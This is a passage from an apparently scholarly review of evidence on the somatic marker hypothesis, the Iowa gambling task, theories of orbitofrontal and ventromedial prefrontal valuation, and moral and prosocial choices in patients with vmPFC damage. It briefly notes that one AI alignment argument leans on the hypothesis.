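Bechara and colleagues also argued, more convincingly, that if knowing a deck is bad makes people sweat, the patients who knew should have sweated too. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an explanation. In a healthy brain, knowledge might guide both the choice and the sweating, and damage to the vmPFC might cut the paths from knowledge to both. The patients would then know which decks were bad but fail to sweat and choose badly, even though sweating had no influence on the choice. The 1997 results fit both this explanation and the somatic marker hypothesis.

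Fernie and Tunney later measured knowledge and skin conductance in the same players. They tested 32 people, half with the original questions and half with the detailed ones. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that point, anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks. Responses after a penalty did differ, but only in players who showed knowledge of the decks. A strong reaction to losing money may help people learn, but the bad decks have the largest penalties, so people may simply react more to a larger loss.

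### What the skin response measures

Even a reliable response before a bad choice would be hard to interpret, because skin conductance rises with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal. In the original game, the bad decks also have the widest swings between winning and losing. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomb and others that gave the good decks the larger rewards and penalties instead. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before drawing from them. This suggests that the response reflects how much is at stake on the next card.

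The Iowa group replied that markers can be positive, so the players in the altered game may have been feeling attraction. This is consistent with Damasio's theory, but it means that a brain relying on bodily responses would need another signal to tell attraction from alarm. Maia and McClelland note that the group had not produced evidence of such a signal.

The timing of the skin responses is also uncertain. When monkeys played a simplified version of the game, their skin responses came after the decision, while they were waiting for the reward. Skin conductance changes slowly, and the few seconds before a person turns a card could easily include both the choice and the wait for the result.

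Some people learn the game without showing the response. Dunn and colleagues cite a study that divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players responded more before bad choices, although the moderate players had also learned to prefer the good decks.

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of healthy people, with 1,147 participants in total. Nearly all of these studies measured how much more a person responded before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. Stronger anticipatory responses went with better play, but the correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in how well people play. There was no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. The correlation does not show which came first, since players who have worked out which decks are bad might both sweat more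 before drawing from them and draw from them less often.

In the other analysis, Simonovic and colleagues tested whether people respond more before bad choices on average, as the Iowa group originally reported. Eight studies with 678 participants gave an effect of 0.10, or about 1% of the variation. Here they did find signs of publication bias. Two studies with 12 participants each reported effects above 0.7, while none of the other six exceeded 0.22. The bias may not change the overall estimate much, though, because one study of 445 people carries 68% of the weight and found an effect of 0.09. The average difference between good and bad decks is probably real but very small.

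Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a simpler game. On each turn, players chose one of two machines and won or lost 10 points. One machine always had a 50% chance of winning. The other had a 70% chance for the first 40 turns, an average gain of 4 points a turn, and then a 30% chance, an average loss of 4 points. In a second, longer experiment, its chance of winning returned to 70% after turn 120. Each experiment had 36 players.

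In both experiments, players learned to prefer the better machine before the first change, choosing it about 14 times in 20. If somatic markers guide such learning, skin conductance just before a turn should have been higher when a player was about to choose the worse machine. It was higher in the first 40 turns of the first experiment, but the effect disappeared once Wright and Rakow controlled for how long the person had been playing. They found no effect after the change, and in the second experiment these anticipatory responses did not reliably predict good choices either.

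These results are weak evidence against the hypothesis. In the first experiment, players chose the better machine only about half the time at the end, so there was little relearning for a marker to guide. The game also had no loss comparable to the $1,250 penalty in deck B, and losing 10 points may not provoke much emotion. Wright and Rakow call for much larger samples.

### People with less feedback from the body

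If the body loop matters, people who get less information from their bodies should do badly on the Iowa gambling task. Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that damages the nerves controlling sweating, heart rate and other automatic functions, so the usual bodily responses to emotion disappear. Dunn and colleagues report that six people with this disease did significantly better on the task than the comparison group. The small sample could easily explain a failure to detect a deficit, but it probably doesn't explain an advantage.

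People whose spinal cords had been severed at the sixth neck vertebra also played as well as healthy people. The only contrary result came from 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves, whose play was mildly impaired. As of 2006, that result had appeared only in conference abstracts.

Defenders of the hypothesis point out that each group kept some bodily feedback. A spinal injury leaves hormones and the nerves of the face intact, and pure autonomic failure leaves signals from the muscles. Patients could also rely on the as-if loop, which needs no signals from the body and was part of Damasio's hypothesis from the start. But scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that help represent the state of the body. If their as-if loop was damaged as well, the hypothesis should predict at least some difficulty.

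Bechara suggested in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. That would make the hypothesis easier to test, but it would also make the results more damaging to it. Outcomes in the Iowa gambling task are highly uncertain, so players should rely on the body loop, yet people with severely reduced bodily feedback can win at it.

Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone could block every route from the body and the as-if loop at the same time, so a defender of the hypothesis can always explain away a normal score. But if the brain can mark an option as good or bad without any help from the body, the marker is no longer distinctively somatic. It is then a brain signal about how good an option is, and many theories that say nothing about the body include such a signal.

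### Reshuffled decks

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether the patients did badly because of the order of the cards. They kept each deck's wins and losses the same but rearranged the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at the start. vmPFC patients then played about as well as healthy people, according to both Maia and McClelland, and Dunn and colleagues.

This result is hard to reconcile with Damasio's account of the patients. The reshuffled game is as uncertain as the original, and each deck pays the same in the long run as it did before, so people who had lost their somatic markers should have failed it too. The patients could evidently learn from wins and losses which decks to prefer. In the original game, they had struggled to abandon a preference they had learned from early wins.

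Psychologists call this ability *reversal learning*, and simpler tests show the same weakness. In a 1994 experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients saw one of two patterns on a touch screen. Touching one won a point, and touching the other lost a point. Once the patients had learned this, the experimenters switched which pattern won and which lost. The patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept responding as before. Their injuries extended further to the side than those of the Iowa patients, but Fellows and Farah later found normal initial learning and poor reversal in people with damage confined to the vmPFC. In both studies, patients who had more trouble with reversal also had more trouble in daily life.

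Only three people in the 1997 gambling experiment knew the right strategy and still chose badly, which alone would be weak evidence for any theory. Rolls and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action in the touch-screen patients, whose task had only two patterns and one rule. Difficulty in weighing many uncertain prospects, which is where Damasio thought markers were most useful, cannot explain the gap in a task that simple.

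In a 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that anyone who abandons a habit needs a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that vmPFC patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but go back to it sooner and more often. They added that many of these patients, like EVR, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule also changes.

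Someone could be good at the card-sorting test and poor at reversal learning, because the two tasks require different kinds of change. In card sorting, the player has to attend to a new feature of the cards, whereas in reversal learning the same two options swap payoffs.

The idea that somatic markers act only as a stop signal, helping people drop an old preference, is harder to dismiss, but it gives markers a much smaller role than Damasio proposed. He thought they tagged both good and bad options, and the reshuffled game suggests that patients can form preferences without them. Dunn and colleagues also cite evidence that reversal learning does not require an intact amygdala, one of the main structures through which the vmPFC acts on the body in Damasio's account.

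Reversal may not be the whole explanation either. People with schizophrenia who had marked negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, learned the original card game normally but played at chance when the experimenters then kept changing which decks were good. If the original game were only a test of reversal, these patients should have had trouble with it too, unless their problem was mild and built up with each change.

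One patient, RMB, provides a more direct test of whether lost emotion causes poor play. RMB had damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe, including part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The patient did badly at the Iowa gambling task but reported normal feelings about emotional pictures and had normal bodily responses to them. A person can therefore do badly at the task even when their emotional reactions look largely intact. The case is not conclusive, because RMB might still have lacked the specific responses that come before a risky card.

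### What the patients' troubles owe to the hypothesis

The claim about timing has fared worst in tests. Players know a good deal about the decks early on, and nobody has clearly shown that a bodily warning comes before this knowledge. There is also little evidence that people need feedback from the body to play well. Healthy people seem to react slightly more before drawing from a bad deck, but they may be reacting to the size of the stakes. The patients' weak responses to disturbing pictures and risky cards are more striking, and they fit Damasio's idea that the vmPFC connects the meaning of a situation to a bodily state. It is still unclear whether losing that connection causes the patients' bad decisions, and the results with reshuffled decks make it less likely to be the main cause.

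None of this changes what happened to the patients, which would still need explaining if the hypothesis were wrong. Eslinger and Damasio published EVR's case before the somatic marker hypothesis existed. Bechara and colleagues make a similar point in their own defence, saying that the hypothesis came from observing patients and that the card game came later.

The distinction matters because some arguments about AI rely on the somatic marker hypothesis as well as the patient cases. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, for example, depends on the claim that the patients' judgement fails because the tags are missing. The cases are evidence that judgement can fail while intelligence survives, but they do not show that missing tags are the reason.

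The Iowa gambling task is also an imperfect guide to the trouble it was designed to detect. Dunn and colleagues report that about a fifth of healthy adults choose mostly from the bad decks, and presumably most of them manage their jobs and savings well enough. MJ, by contrast, played the game normally but struggled with everyday choices.

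## Whether the damaged region is a value module

Patel guessed that the man with the socks had lost something like a value function, a part with a single job. Traditional chess programs have such a part, an evaluation function that scores each position so that a search routine can use the scores to pick a move. Without the evaluation function, the program could still list every legal move but would have no basis for choosing among them.

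In this strict sense, a *value module* computes how good the options are for other parts of the system to use, and does little else. If the vmPFC were a value module, damage to it should leave people unable to rank their options but otherwise much the same. MJ's skilful betting and the patients' success with reshuffled decks count against this, though both games offered only a few simple options.

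Much of the evidence about how the region works comes from monkeys, and more of it concerns the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) than the vmPFC. Many recordings of value-related neurons come from the central OFC, next to the medial part that belongs to the vmPFC. Human injuries often damage both parts, so the monkey results are relevant to the patients, but they do not exactly match any one patient's injury.

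### A common scale or a map

In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) sets out the two leading theories of what the OFC does. According to the *value theory*, the OFC represents how much each option is worth. Many supporters add that it uses a single scale, which lets people compare things as different as a meal and a day off. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, a 2026 defence of this idea, describes value as one number for how good or bad an option seems to the person choosing.

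Recordings from monkeys support the value theory. Single neurons in the central OFC respond according to the size or probability of an expected reward. Some OFC neurons respond to a smell paired with a particular juice, and respond less once the monkey has drunk its fill of that juice. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes neurons whose response to an offer stays the same whatever the alternative is. That would keep preferences consistent, because if A is worth 5, B 3 and C 1 in every comparison, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Electrical stimulation of the central OFC can also shift a monkey's choices towards the option it saw while the current was off.

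According to the *task-state theory*, the OFC tracks which situation a person is in and where each action would lead. Barack gives the example of someone waiting to cross a street. Stepping out leads to the far side with a probability of 0.6 and to hospital with a probability of 0.4, while waiting leaves them on the pavement.

This map contains no values. If reaching the far side is worth 10 points and a hospital stay is worth −100, stepping out is worth $0.6\times 10-0.4\times 100=-34$ points on average. A brain region that supplied only the two probabilities would be essential to this calculation, but it would not be a value module.

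People often have to infer or remember part of their situation. Barack describes an experiment by Schuck and colleagues in which people saw a face and a house overlaid in one picture and judged whether one of them was young or old. They had to switch between judging faces and judging houses when the age changed, so they had to remember what they had been judging. Of the OFC's divisions, only the medial part carried all the hidden information that the task required. This part lies within the vmPFC, so the result is especially relevant to the patients.

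### When a reward changes

Both theories can explain poor reversal learning. On the value theory, the OFC should lower the value of a previously rewarded option once it stops bringing rewards, and damage leaves the old value unchanged. But Barack points out that monkeys with OFC damage learn new pairings of objects and rewards normally and remember old ones. If the OFC stored the values, damage should impair both abilities.

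Task-state theorists say reversal learning involves two situations, one in which choosing A is rewarded and one in which choosing B is. A healthy animal can recognise that the situation has changed and switch at once. An animal with a damaged OFC treats both situations as one and has to revise its estimates gradually, using slower learning circuits elsewhere. For example, under the learning rule used to analyse MJ's bets, an estimate of 0.9 takes three losses to fall below 0.5 if the learning rate is 0.2. This account explains why initial learning survives the damage.

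The deficit is less reliable than either explanation suggests. Barack cites recent work in which monkeys with OFC damage had no trouble with reversals. *Economic and social values in the brain* cites six human studies that found a deficit after vmPFC damage and one that did not. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* (2015) also reports that patients won about as many points and completed about as many reversals as the comparison group. These patients were less disabled than those in an earlier study, averaging 20.6 out of 21 on a measure of everyday independence, compared with 17.8. Their injuries also largely spared the lateral OFC, which was sometimes damaged in earlier patients. Damage outside the vmPFC may therefore cause some of the trouble with reversals.

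*Devaluation* experiments change how much someone wants a reward without changing how to get it. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (Reber, Feinstein and colleagues, 2017) tested six patients with vmPFC damage. Participants learned to press one button for a sweet food and another for a savoury one, which they liked about equally. They then ate as much as they could of one food and went back to the buttons, knowing that they would later eat whatever they earned. Healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage now pressed less often for the food they had just eaten. The vmPFC patients pressed for it as often as before, although they too rated it as less desirable.

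According to the value theory, the patients failed to lower the value of the button when they lost their appetite for the food. Task-state theorists treat the food's current value as part of the task state. On their account, a person without the OFC to update that state relies on general preferences held elsewhere in the brain, which don't change when the person is full. Because this explanation includes values in the task state, the experiment cannot decide between the two theories.

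The patients' ratings matter more for deciding whether the damaged region is a value module. They show that some part of the brain had correctly judged that the food was now less appealing, but the patients did not use that judgement when they pressed the buttons. The chess program would have a similar fault if its evaluation function returned the right score but its search routine failed to use it.

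Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, point out a weakness in the design. The machines kept delivering food during the final test, so healthy people may have learned to press less as unwanted food piled up, and the patients may have been slow to adjust to any change. Manohar and Akam suggest holding back the food until the test is over and adding a comparison where one button stops delivering food altogether.

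Experiments that temporarily disrupt the OFC suggest that several areas help adjust choices when appetite changes. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, Murray and colleagues (2015) switched off parts of the central OFC in monkeys. When the back part was off before a filling meal, the monkeys kept choosing the food they had just filled up on, but switching it off after the meal had no effect. Switching off the front part affected their choices only when it was done after the meal. The back part therefore seems to update the food's value, while the front part helps apply that value to the choice.

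Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, used magnetic pulses on 48 healthy people to disrupt brain networks linked to the lateral OFC, which is outside the vmPFC. Participants learned which symbols predicted sweet or savoury food smells, and the next day they ate a meal matching one of the smells. Disrupting the back part's network before the meal made them more likely to keep choosing symbols for the smell they had tired of. Disrupting the front part's network a day earlier, before they learned the symbols, had a similar effect. The evidence that the front part has a special role in learning is weaker, because the effects of disrupting the two networks on the first day did not differ significantly. In every condition, people rated the smell as less pleasant after the meal.

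### Evidence against each theory

Some OFC neurons signal which rule applies in a card-sorting task, and a rule is not the value of an option. Animals with OFC damage can also still learn which objects bring rewards. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the value theory. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, one of the theory's leading supporters, responds to the finding about learning by distinguishing the values used in choosing from those used in learning. Barack describes this as a refinement of the theory. The distinction protects the theory from the evidence on learning, but it also means that poor reversal learning is no longer clear evidence for the theory.

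The task-state theory is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Baxter and colleagues. Monkeys earned a reward by choosing pictures from one group four times in a row. They could then earn another by choosing once from a second group, before returning to the first. Nothing on the screen showed which group a picture belonged to or which strategy was due. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones, although they had to keep track of the kind of hidden information that the theory assigns to the OFC. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports that damage further to the side disrupted performance on such a task but left monkeys able to respond to devaluation. OFC damage did impair that response. Other regions, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also represent task states.

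One proposed reconciliation is that the OFC sets or updates the values of each task state. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, tested a related idea by teaching two monkeys two sets of values for the same pictures. A cue at the start of each trial showed which set applied, and the monkeys then chose between pictures. They chose correctly on at least 93% of trials with either set.

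Neurons in the hippocampus signalled the current list when the cue appeared. OFC neurons did so mainly when the monkey had to choose, and many of them signalled value under one list but not the other. A computer program trained to read values from OFC activity under one list did much worse under the other. Elston and Wallis see this as evidence against a common scale for every situation. But the rewards differed only in amount, so the monkeys never had to compare different kinds of reward, which is the main purpose of a common scale.

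If this picture is right, the OFC computes how good the options are, but it needs information about the situation from elsewhere. A mistake in that information would produce a wrong valuation even if the OFC was working perfectly.

### Ordered but unsteady preferences

A person who had lost the only part of the brain that could value options might have no consistent ranking of them. Several earlier studies seemed to find this, because people with vmPFC damage more often made *choice cycles*, choosing A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Someone with truly cyclic preferences might keep paying to swap one option for another and end up with the one they started with.

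A cycle can also come from someone who has a consistent ranking each time she chooses. Suppose a woman usually ranks three chocolate bars A, B, C, but on one choice in five she ranks them C, B, A. Following her usual ranking, she takes A over B and then B over C. On her third choice the ranking is reversed, so she takes C over A, which completes the cycle.

If her frame of mind on each choice is independent of the others, the chance of this cycle is $0.8\times0.8\times0.2=12.8\%$. The chance of the reverse cycle is $0.2\times0.2\times0.8=3.2\%$, for a total of 16%. If she reversed her ranking on only one choice in twenty, the total would be just under 5%. She could therefore produce more cycles just because her preferences vary more.

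Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They tested 13 people with damage to the vmPFC or OFC, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people. Everyone made 605 choices, each between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles. The items within each category were close in value.

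Most of the choices came from small sets of five items. Each set gave ten pairs, and every pair came up 15 times. Yu and colleagues could therefore estimate how often a person preferred one item to another and test whether a mixture of ordinary rankings could produce those frequencies. If $P_{AB}$ is the probability of choosing A over B, such a mixture must satisfy this rule for every three items:

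$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$$

The rule follows from what a ranking is. Whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A also ranks above C, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C at the same time. The woman with the chocolate bars satisfies the rule, because $0.8+0.8-0.8=0.8$. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle might choose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each. That person would choose A over C only 10% of the time, which gives a score of $0.9+0.9-0.1=1.7$ and breaks the rule.

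Each of the 13 patients took the test once in each category, and none of the 39 tests showed a significant violation. The patients' choices satisfied the rule in 34 tests, and chance could explain the departures in the other five, though one was borderline. With only 15 repetitions of each pair, the test might miss a mild violation, but it did detect violations in four healthy people and one person with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, mostly in choices between gambles.

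Yu and colleagues also counted cycles in larger sets of ten or eleven items, showing each pair only once. They ranked the items by how often a person chose them and counted every choice that went against the ranking as cyclical. The patients made cyclical choices 9.93% of the time, compared with 5.71% for healthy people. The rate for people with other frontal damage was 9.09%, not significantly different from the patients' rate. Earlier studies had found the increase only after damage to the vmPFC or OFC. Yu and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they included gambles, and other frontal areas also matter for decisions about risk.

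The groups differed most clearly in how steady their preferences were. Yu and colleagues fitted a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence for one option or the other. The patients' evidence was noisier than either comparison group's, while the other features of their decisions were similar. When patients chose against their own usual ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for healthy people. Nothing in these choices resembled EVR's hours of indecision over restaurants.

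These results suggest that the vmPFC is not the only place where the brain values options. If it were, the patients would have had to choose by habit or simple rules, which would not reliably produce ordered preferences. Yu and colleagues think that several regions contribute to valuation and can partly make up for the damage. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports that neurons in the amygdalas of two monkeys combined the size and probability of a reward in a way that matched each animal's preferences. The ventral striatum also carries value signals.

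The vmPFC might keep people's preferences consistent without computing value. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may help people remember what they chose before, or recognise a familiar setting and use the preferences that go with it.

### Combining attributes

*Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews experiments on how people with damage to the vmPFC or OFC combine the different features of their options. When choosing between political candidates, these patients gave less weight than other people to how competent a candidate looked, but about the usual weight to attractiveness. When judging artworks, they gave less weight to emotional content but used visual balance much as other people did. Their judgements were reliable even though they were based on different features. Vaidya and Fellows also report that the patients chose between artworks as consistently as other people,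 so the extra variability that Yu and colleagues found does not appear in every experiment.

The patients may have difficulty when the worth of one feature depends on another. In one experiment that Vaidya and Fellows describe, people learned the values of artificial objects. The value of some objects was the sum of the values of their features, and the 12 patients handled these normally. For other objects, only the combination of two features predicted the value, and the patients did worse than healthy people and people with other frontal damage.

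An example shows why this is harder. If red squares and blue circles are worth £5, while red circles and blue squares are worth nothing, then red objects, blue objects, squares and circles are all worth £2.50 on average. Someone who values colour and shape separately therefore cannot tell a £5 object from a worthless one.

Choosing a restaurant is a problem of this kind, since an empty dining room may be welcome on a quiet evening out but worrying if the food looks stale. A patient who could judge each feature but not how the features bear on one another might list many considerations without reaching a decision. This would fit EVR's behaviour better than a total loss of valuation, but nobody tested him this way. It is also unclear how widely the explanation applies, because *Economic and social values in the brain* mentions a study in which patients weighed the features of houses much as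 other people did.

### Sticking with a goal

The vmPFC also seems to affect how firmly people hold on to a goal they have chosen. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a fishing game. Players filled a net with crab, octopus or fish and earned a reward only when it was full. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again. The amount of each kind on offer changed from turn to turn.

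Suppose a player's net can hold 40 units and already contains 20 units of crab. The offer of crab then falls to 2 units a turn, while the offer of fish rises to 10. If the offers stay the same after that, the player can fill the net in ten more turns by continuing to collect crab, or in only four by throwing the crab away and switching to fish.

The 30 healthy people who played the game in a scanner tended to stay with their current catch longer than they should have, judged against a model that simulated how the offers might change. They became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how full the net was, even between decisions. People whose vmPFC tracked this more strongly were more reluctant to switch, and in a separate task they were better at remembering where the picture of their current catch had appeared. Holton and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC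 keeps attention on the current goal, which makes alternatives less tempting.

They then tested people with damage to various brain regions. The abstract gives 26 patients, but the results cover 23. The vmPFC was the only region where damage was associated with less excessive persistence. The five patients with vmPFC damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random than those of the other groups.

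The sample is small, and the advantage in speed partly follows from how the region was chosen. Holton and colleagues had selected it because damage there was associated with lower persistence, and most players of this game do better if they persist less. The scans provide better support because they had independently identified almost the same region. Four of the five patients also had damage in the region identified by the scans.

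This result seems to conflict with the devaluation experiment, in which patients persisted too much, possibly because the fishing game shows every offer on the screen, so players can see when another catch has become better. In the devaluation experiment, patients had to connect a button with a food and the food with their current appetite. Damage to the vmPFC might make patients both less committed to a goal and less able to act on information they cannot see. No experiment has tested both effects in the same patients.

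### How well the description fits

The term "damaged valuation circuit" is fair in that the injured tissue contributes to valuing options and helps those values guide choices, but it could wrongly suggest that these patients can no longer tell what is good or bad for them. *Economic and social values in the brain* finds little evidence that vmPFC damage takes away the pleasure of a reward. Combat veterans with damage on both sides reported no unusual loss of pleasure. The review concludes that, at the moment of choice, the region may adjust decisions without being necessary for them.

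The vmPFC is also a poor fit for a module that does little besides valuing, because it appears to help track hidden situations and maintain goals. These roles look more like reasoning or attention than scoring options. Schneider and Koenigs conclude that damage there affects many aspects of thinking, emotion and behaviour. Some of this variety may come from injuries that span several smaller areas with different functions, so a value module could still exist within the damaged region.

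Most patients in these studies also have damage on only one side, so the healthy side may be doing the valuing. MJ's bets count against this as a general explanation because his injury was on both sides, but he is one man and the choices were simple. So far, the patients do not show what a person without a value module would be like, because they still have preferences and mostly act on them.

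## Moral judgement, motivation and the age of injury

The experiments with foods, gambles and artworks measured what options were worth to the patients themselves. Moral values also concern other people, and following them can mean giving up something one wants. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes an "extended common neural currency" hypothesis, on which the same neurons in the vmPFC assign value to money, food, fairness and other people's welfare. The rival hypothesis is that a distinct population of neurons, in the vmPFC or elsewhere, computes value in social situations. If the first hypothesis is right, damage that weakened a patient's concern for others should also change how much the patient values their own rewards.

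### Sacrificing one person to save several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, asked six vmPFC patients what they would do in 50 imagined situations. All six had damage on both sides, acquired in adulthood, and their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. According to family reports and clinical interviews, five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth was affected more mildly. Twelve healthy people and twelve with brain damage elsewhere answered the same questions.

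Eighteen of the situations had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral problems, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Ten other volunteers had rated how emotional the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal actions averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

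The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal problems. On the personal ones, the patients' odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of people with other brain damage. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal problems by how far the comparison groups agreed. On eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone in those groups said no, and so did every patient. The whole difference came from the remaining 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. On each of these, a larger proportion of patients than of either comparison group said yes, and across all 13 the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of saying yes, a patient with odds 4.7 times as high would have a 54% chance. With only six patients,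 the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

A *utilitarian* holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, so many readers took the result to mean that people with less emotion calculate more. But the volunteers rated the eight actions that every patient rejected just as emotional as the 13 that divided people. If only emotional reactions stopped people from harming others, the patients should have accepted some of those eight too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and doing the most good. Both rules forbid abandoning a baby for convenience. When smothering the baby would save several lives, the rules conflict, and healthy people's feelings usually lead them to reject it.

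This explanation is incomplete, because a person can know two conflicting rules without knowing which should take priority. The patients must have weighed the rules somehow, and the experiment does not show how. The wording is also a problem, because each question ("Would you … in order to …?") asked people to predict their own behaviour, and someone could answer yes and still think the action wrong.

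*Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) avoided this problem by asking directly for moral judgements about more ordinary situations and about plain wrongs such as attempted murder. Nine patients injured as adults judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* concludes that these patients judge actions mainly by their outcomes and give too little weight to intentions. Leniency towards a failed poisoning has little to do with saving the greatest number of people, so the patients' judgement has changed in more than one way, although they still know the rules.

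### Refusing unfair offers

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Most responders refuse offers below about a third of the total, according to Frith and Singer (2008) in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer.

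Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had vmPFC patients respond to offers from 22 proposers, each dividing $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. If they had less emotion and calculated more, they should have accepted low offers more readily than other people.

Koenigs and colleagues attribute the two results to different changes in emotion. The patients feel less compassion and guilt, which would matter when they imagine harming a stranger. They also control anger and frustration poorly, which would matter when someone treats them unfairly and real money is at stake. This explanation needs independent support, because one that allows for both too little and too much emotion could fit almost any result. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex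 malformation* provides that support by describing the usual effects of adult injury as blunted emotion and outbursts, often triggered by frustration.

Economists have a way of keeping the two changes apart. In a standard model of how people react to unequal shares, someone who receives $x$ while another person receives $y$ gets a satisfaction of

$$U = x-\alpha\,\max(y-x,\,0)-\beta\,\max(x-y,\,0)$$

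Here $\alpha$ measures how much a person minds having less than the other, which is roughly envy, and $\beta$ measures how much they mind having more, which is roughly guilt. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth $2-6\alpha$ and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses if $\alpha$ is above one third. If the same person has $10 and may give some away, each dollar given costs them a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so they share only if $\beta$ is above one half. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.2 would therefore refuse the $2 offer but give nothing away when the $10 was theirs.

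*Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage* fitted a model with guilt and envy terms to the choices of six patients with vmPFC damage and found that the guilt term was unusually small. The patients' relatives also reported that the patients showed little guilt in everyday life.

The patients may have refused more offers because they were unusually angry, or because they cared less about small sums, so that ordinary indignation outweighed the money. The refusals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

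### Working for a stranger

In most economic games, a player who gives money to someone else keeps less. A patient who gives little might therefore be unusually keen on money or unusually indifferent to other people. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, separated these explanations by asking people to give effort instead of money. They tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. In each round, the player could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The credits went to the player in half of the rounds and to an anonymous person the player had briefly encountered before the game in the other half.

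The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but they earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did and 24% less than people with other brain damage. They were less willing to take on work for the stranger, and when they did take it on, they squeezed hard enough in only 87% of rounds, compared with 95% of the rounds they played for themselves. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time for both. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality", meaning that the patients sometimes agreed to help and then did not put in the effort.

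To measure how much effort put people off, they used a model in which the worth of an offer falls with the square of the effort:

$$V=R-K E^2$$

$R$ is the reward, $E$ is the effort, and $K$ is how much a given effort reduces the reward's appeal. Suppose ten credits require four units of effort. With a $K$ of 0.3, the offer is worth $10-0.3\times16=5.2$ credits, so the player should take it rather than rest for one credit. With a $K$ of 0.6, it is worth 0.4 credits, so resting is better. The vmPFC patients had a $K$ about twice that of people with other brain damage when playing for the stranger, but almost the same $K$ when playing for themselves.

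This makes it harder to call the patients utilitarian. A utilitarian counts a stranger's welfare as much as her own, but these patients favoured themselves more than other people do. Their high rate of yes answers in the dilemmas may therefore come more from a weaker aversion to harming the victim than from a stronger wish to save the rest.

The patients' normal average effort for themselves also seems to count against a single currency for all values, but it may reflect changes in opposite directions that cancel out. When Lockwood and colleagues compared patients with damage in different places, damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC went with less effort for the stranger and more for oneself. Among the vmPFC patients, damage further to the side went with relatively more effort for the stranger and less for oneself.

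Patients with lateral damage helped more than others with vmPFC damage, but this does not show that the injury made them kinder, because nobody had measured their willingness to help beforehand. The maps also rely on comparisons between small numbers of patients, since a location could be included if only five people had damage there. Still, a surgeon or scientist who describes someone simply as a vmPFC patient could be grouping together people whose behaviour towards others has changed in opposite ways.

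### Learning on someone else's behalf

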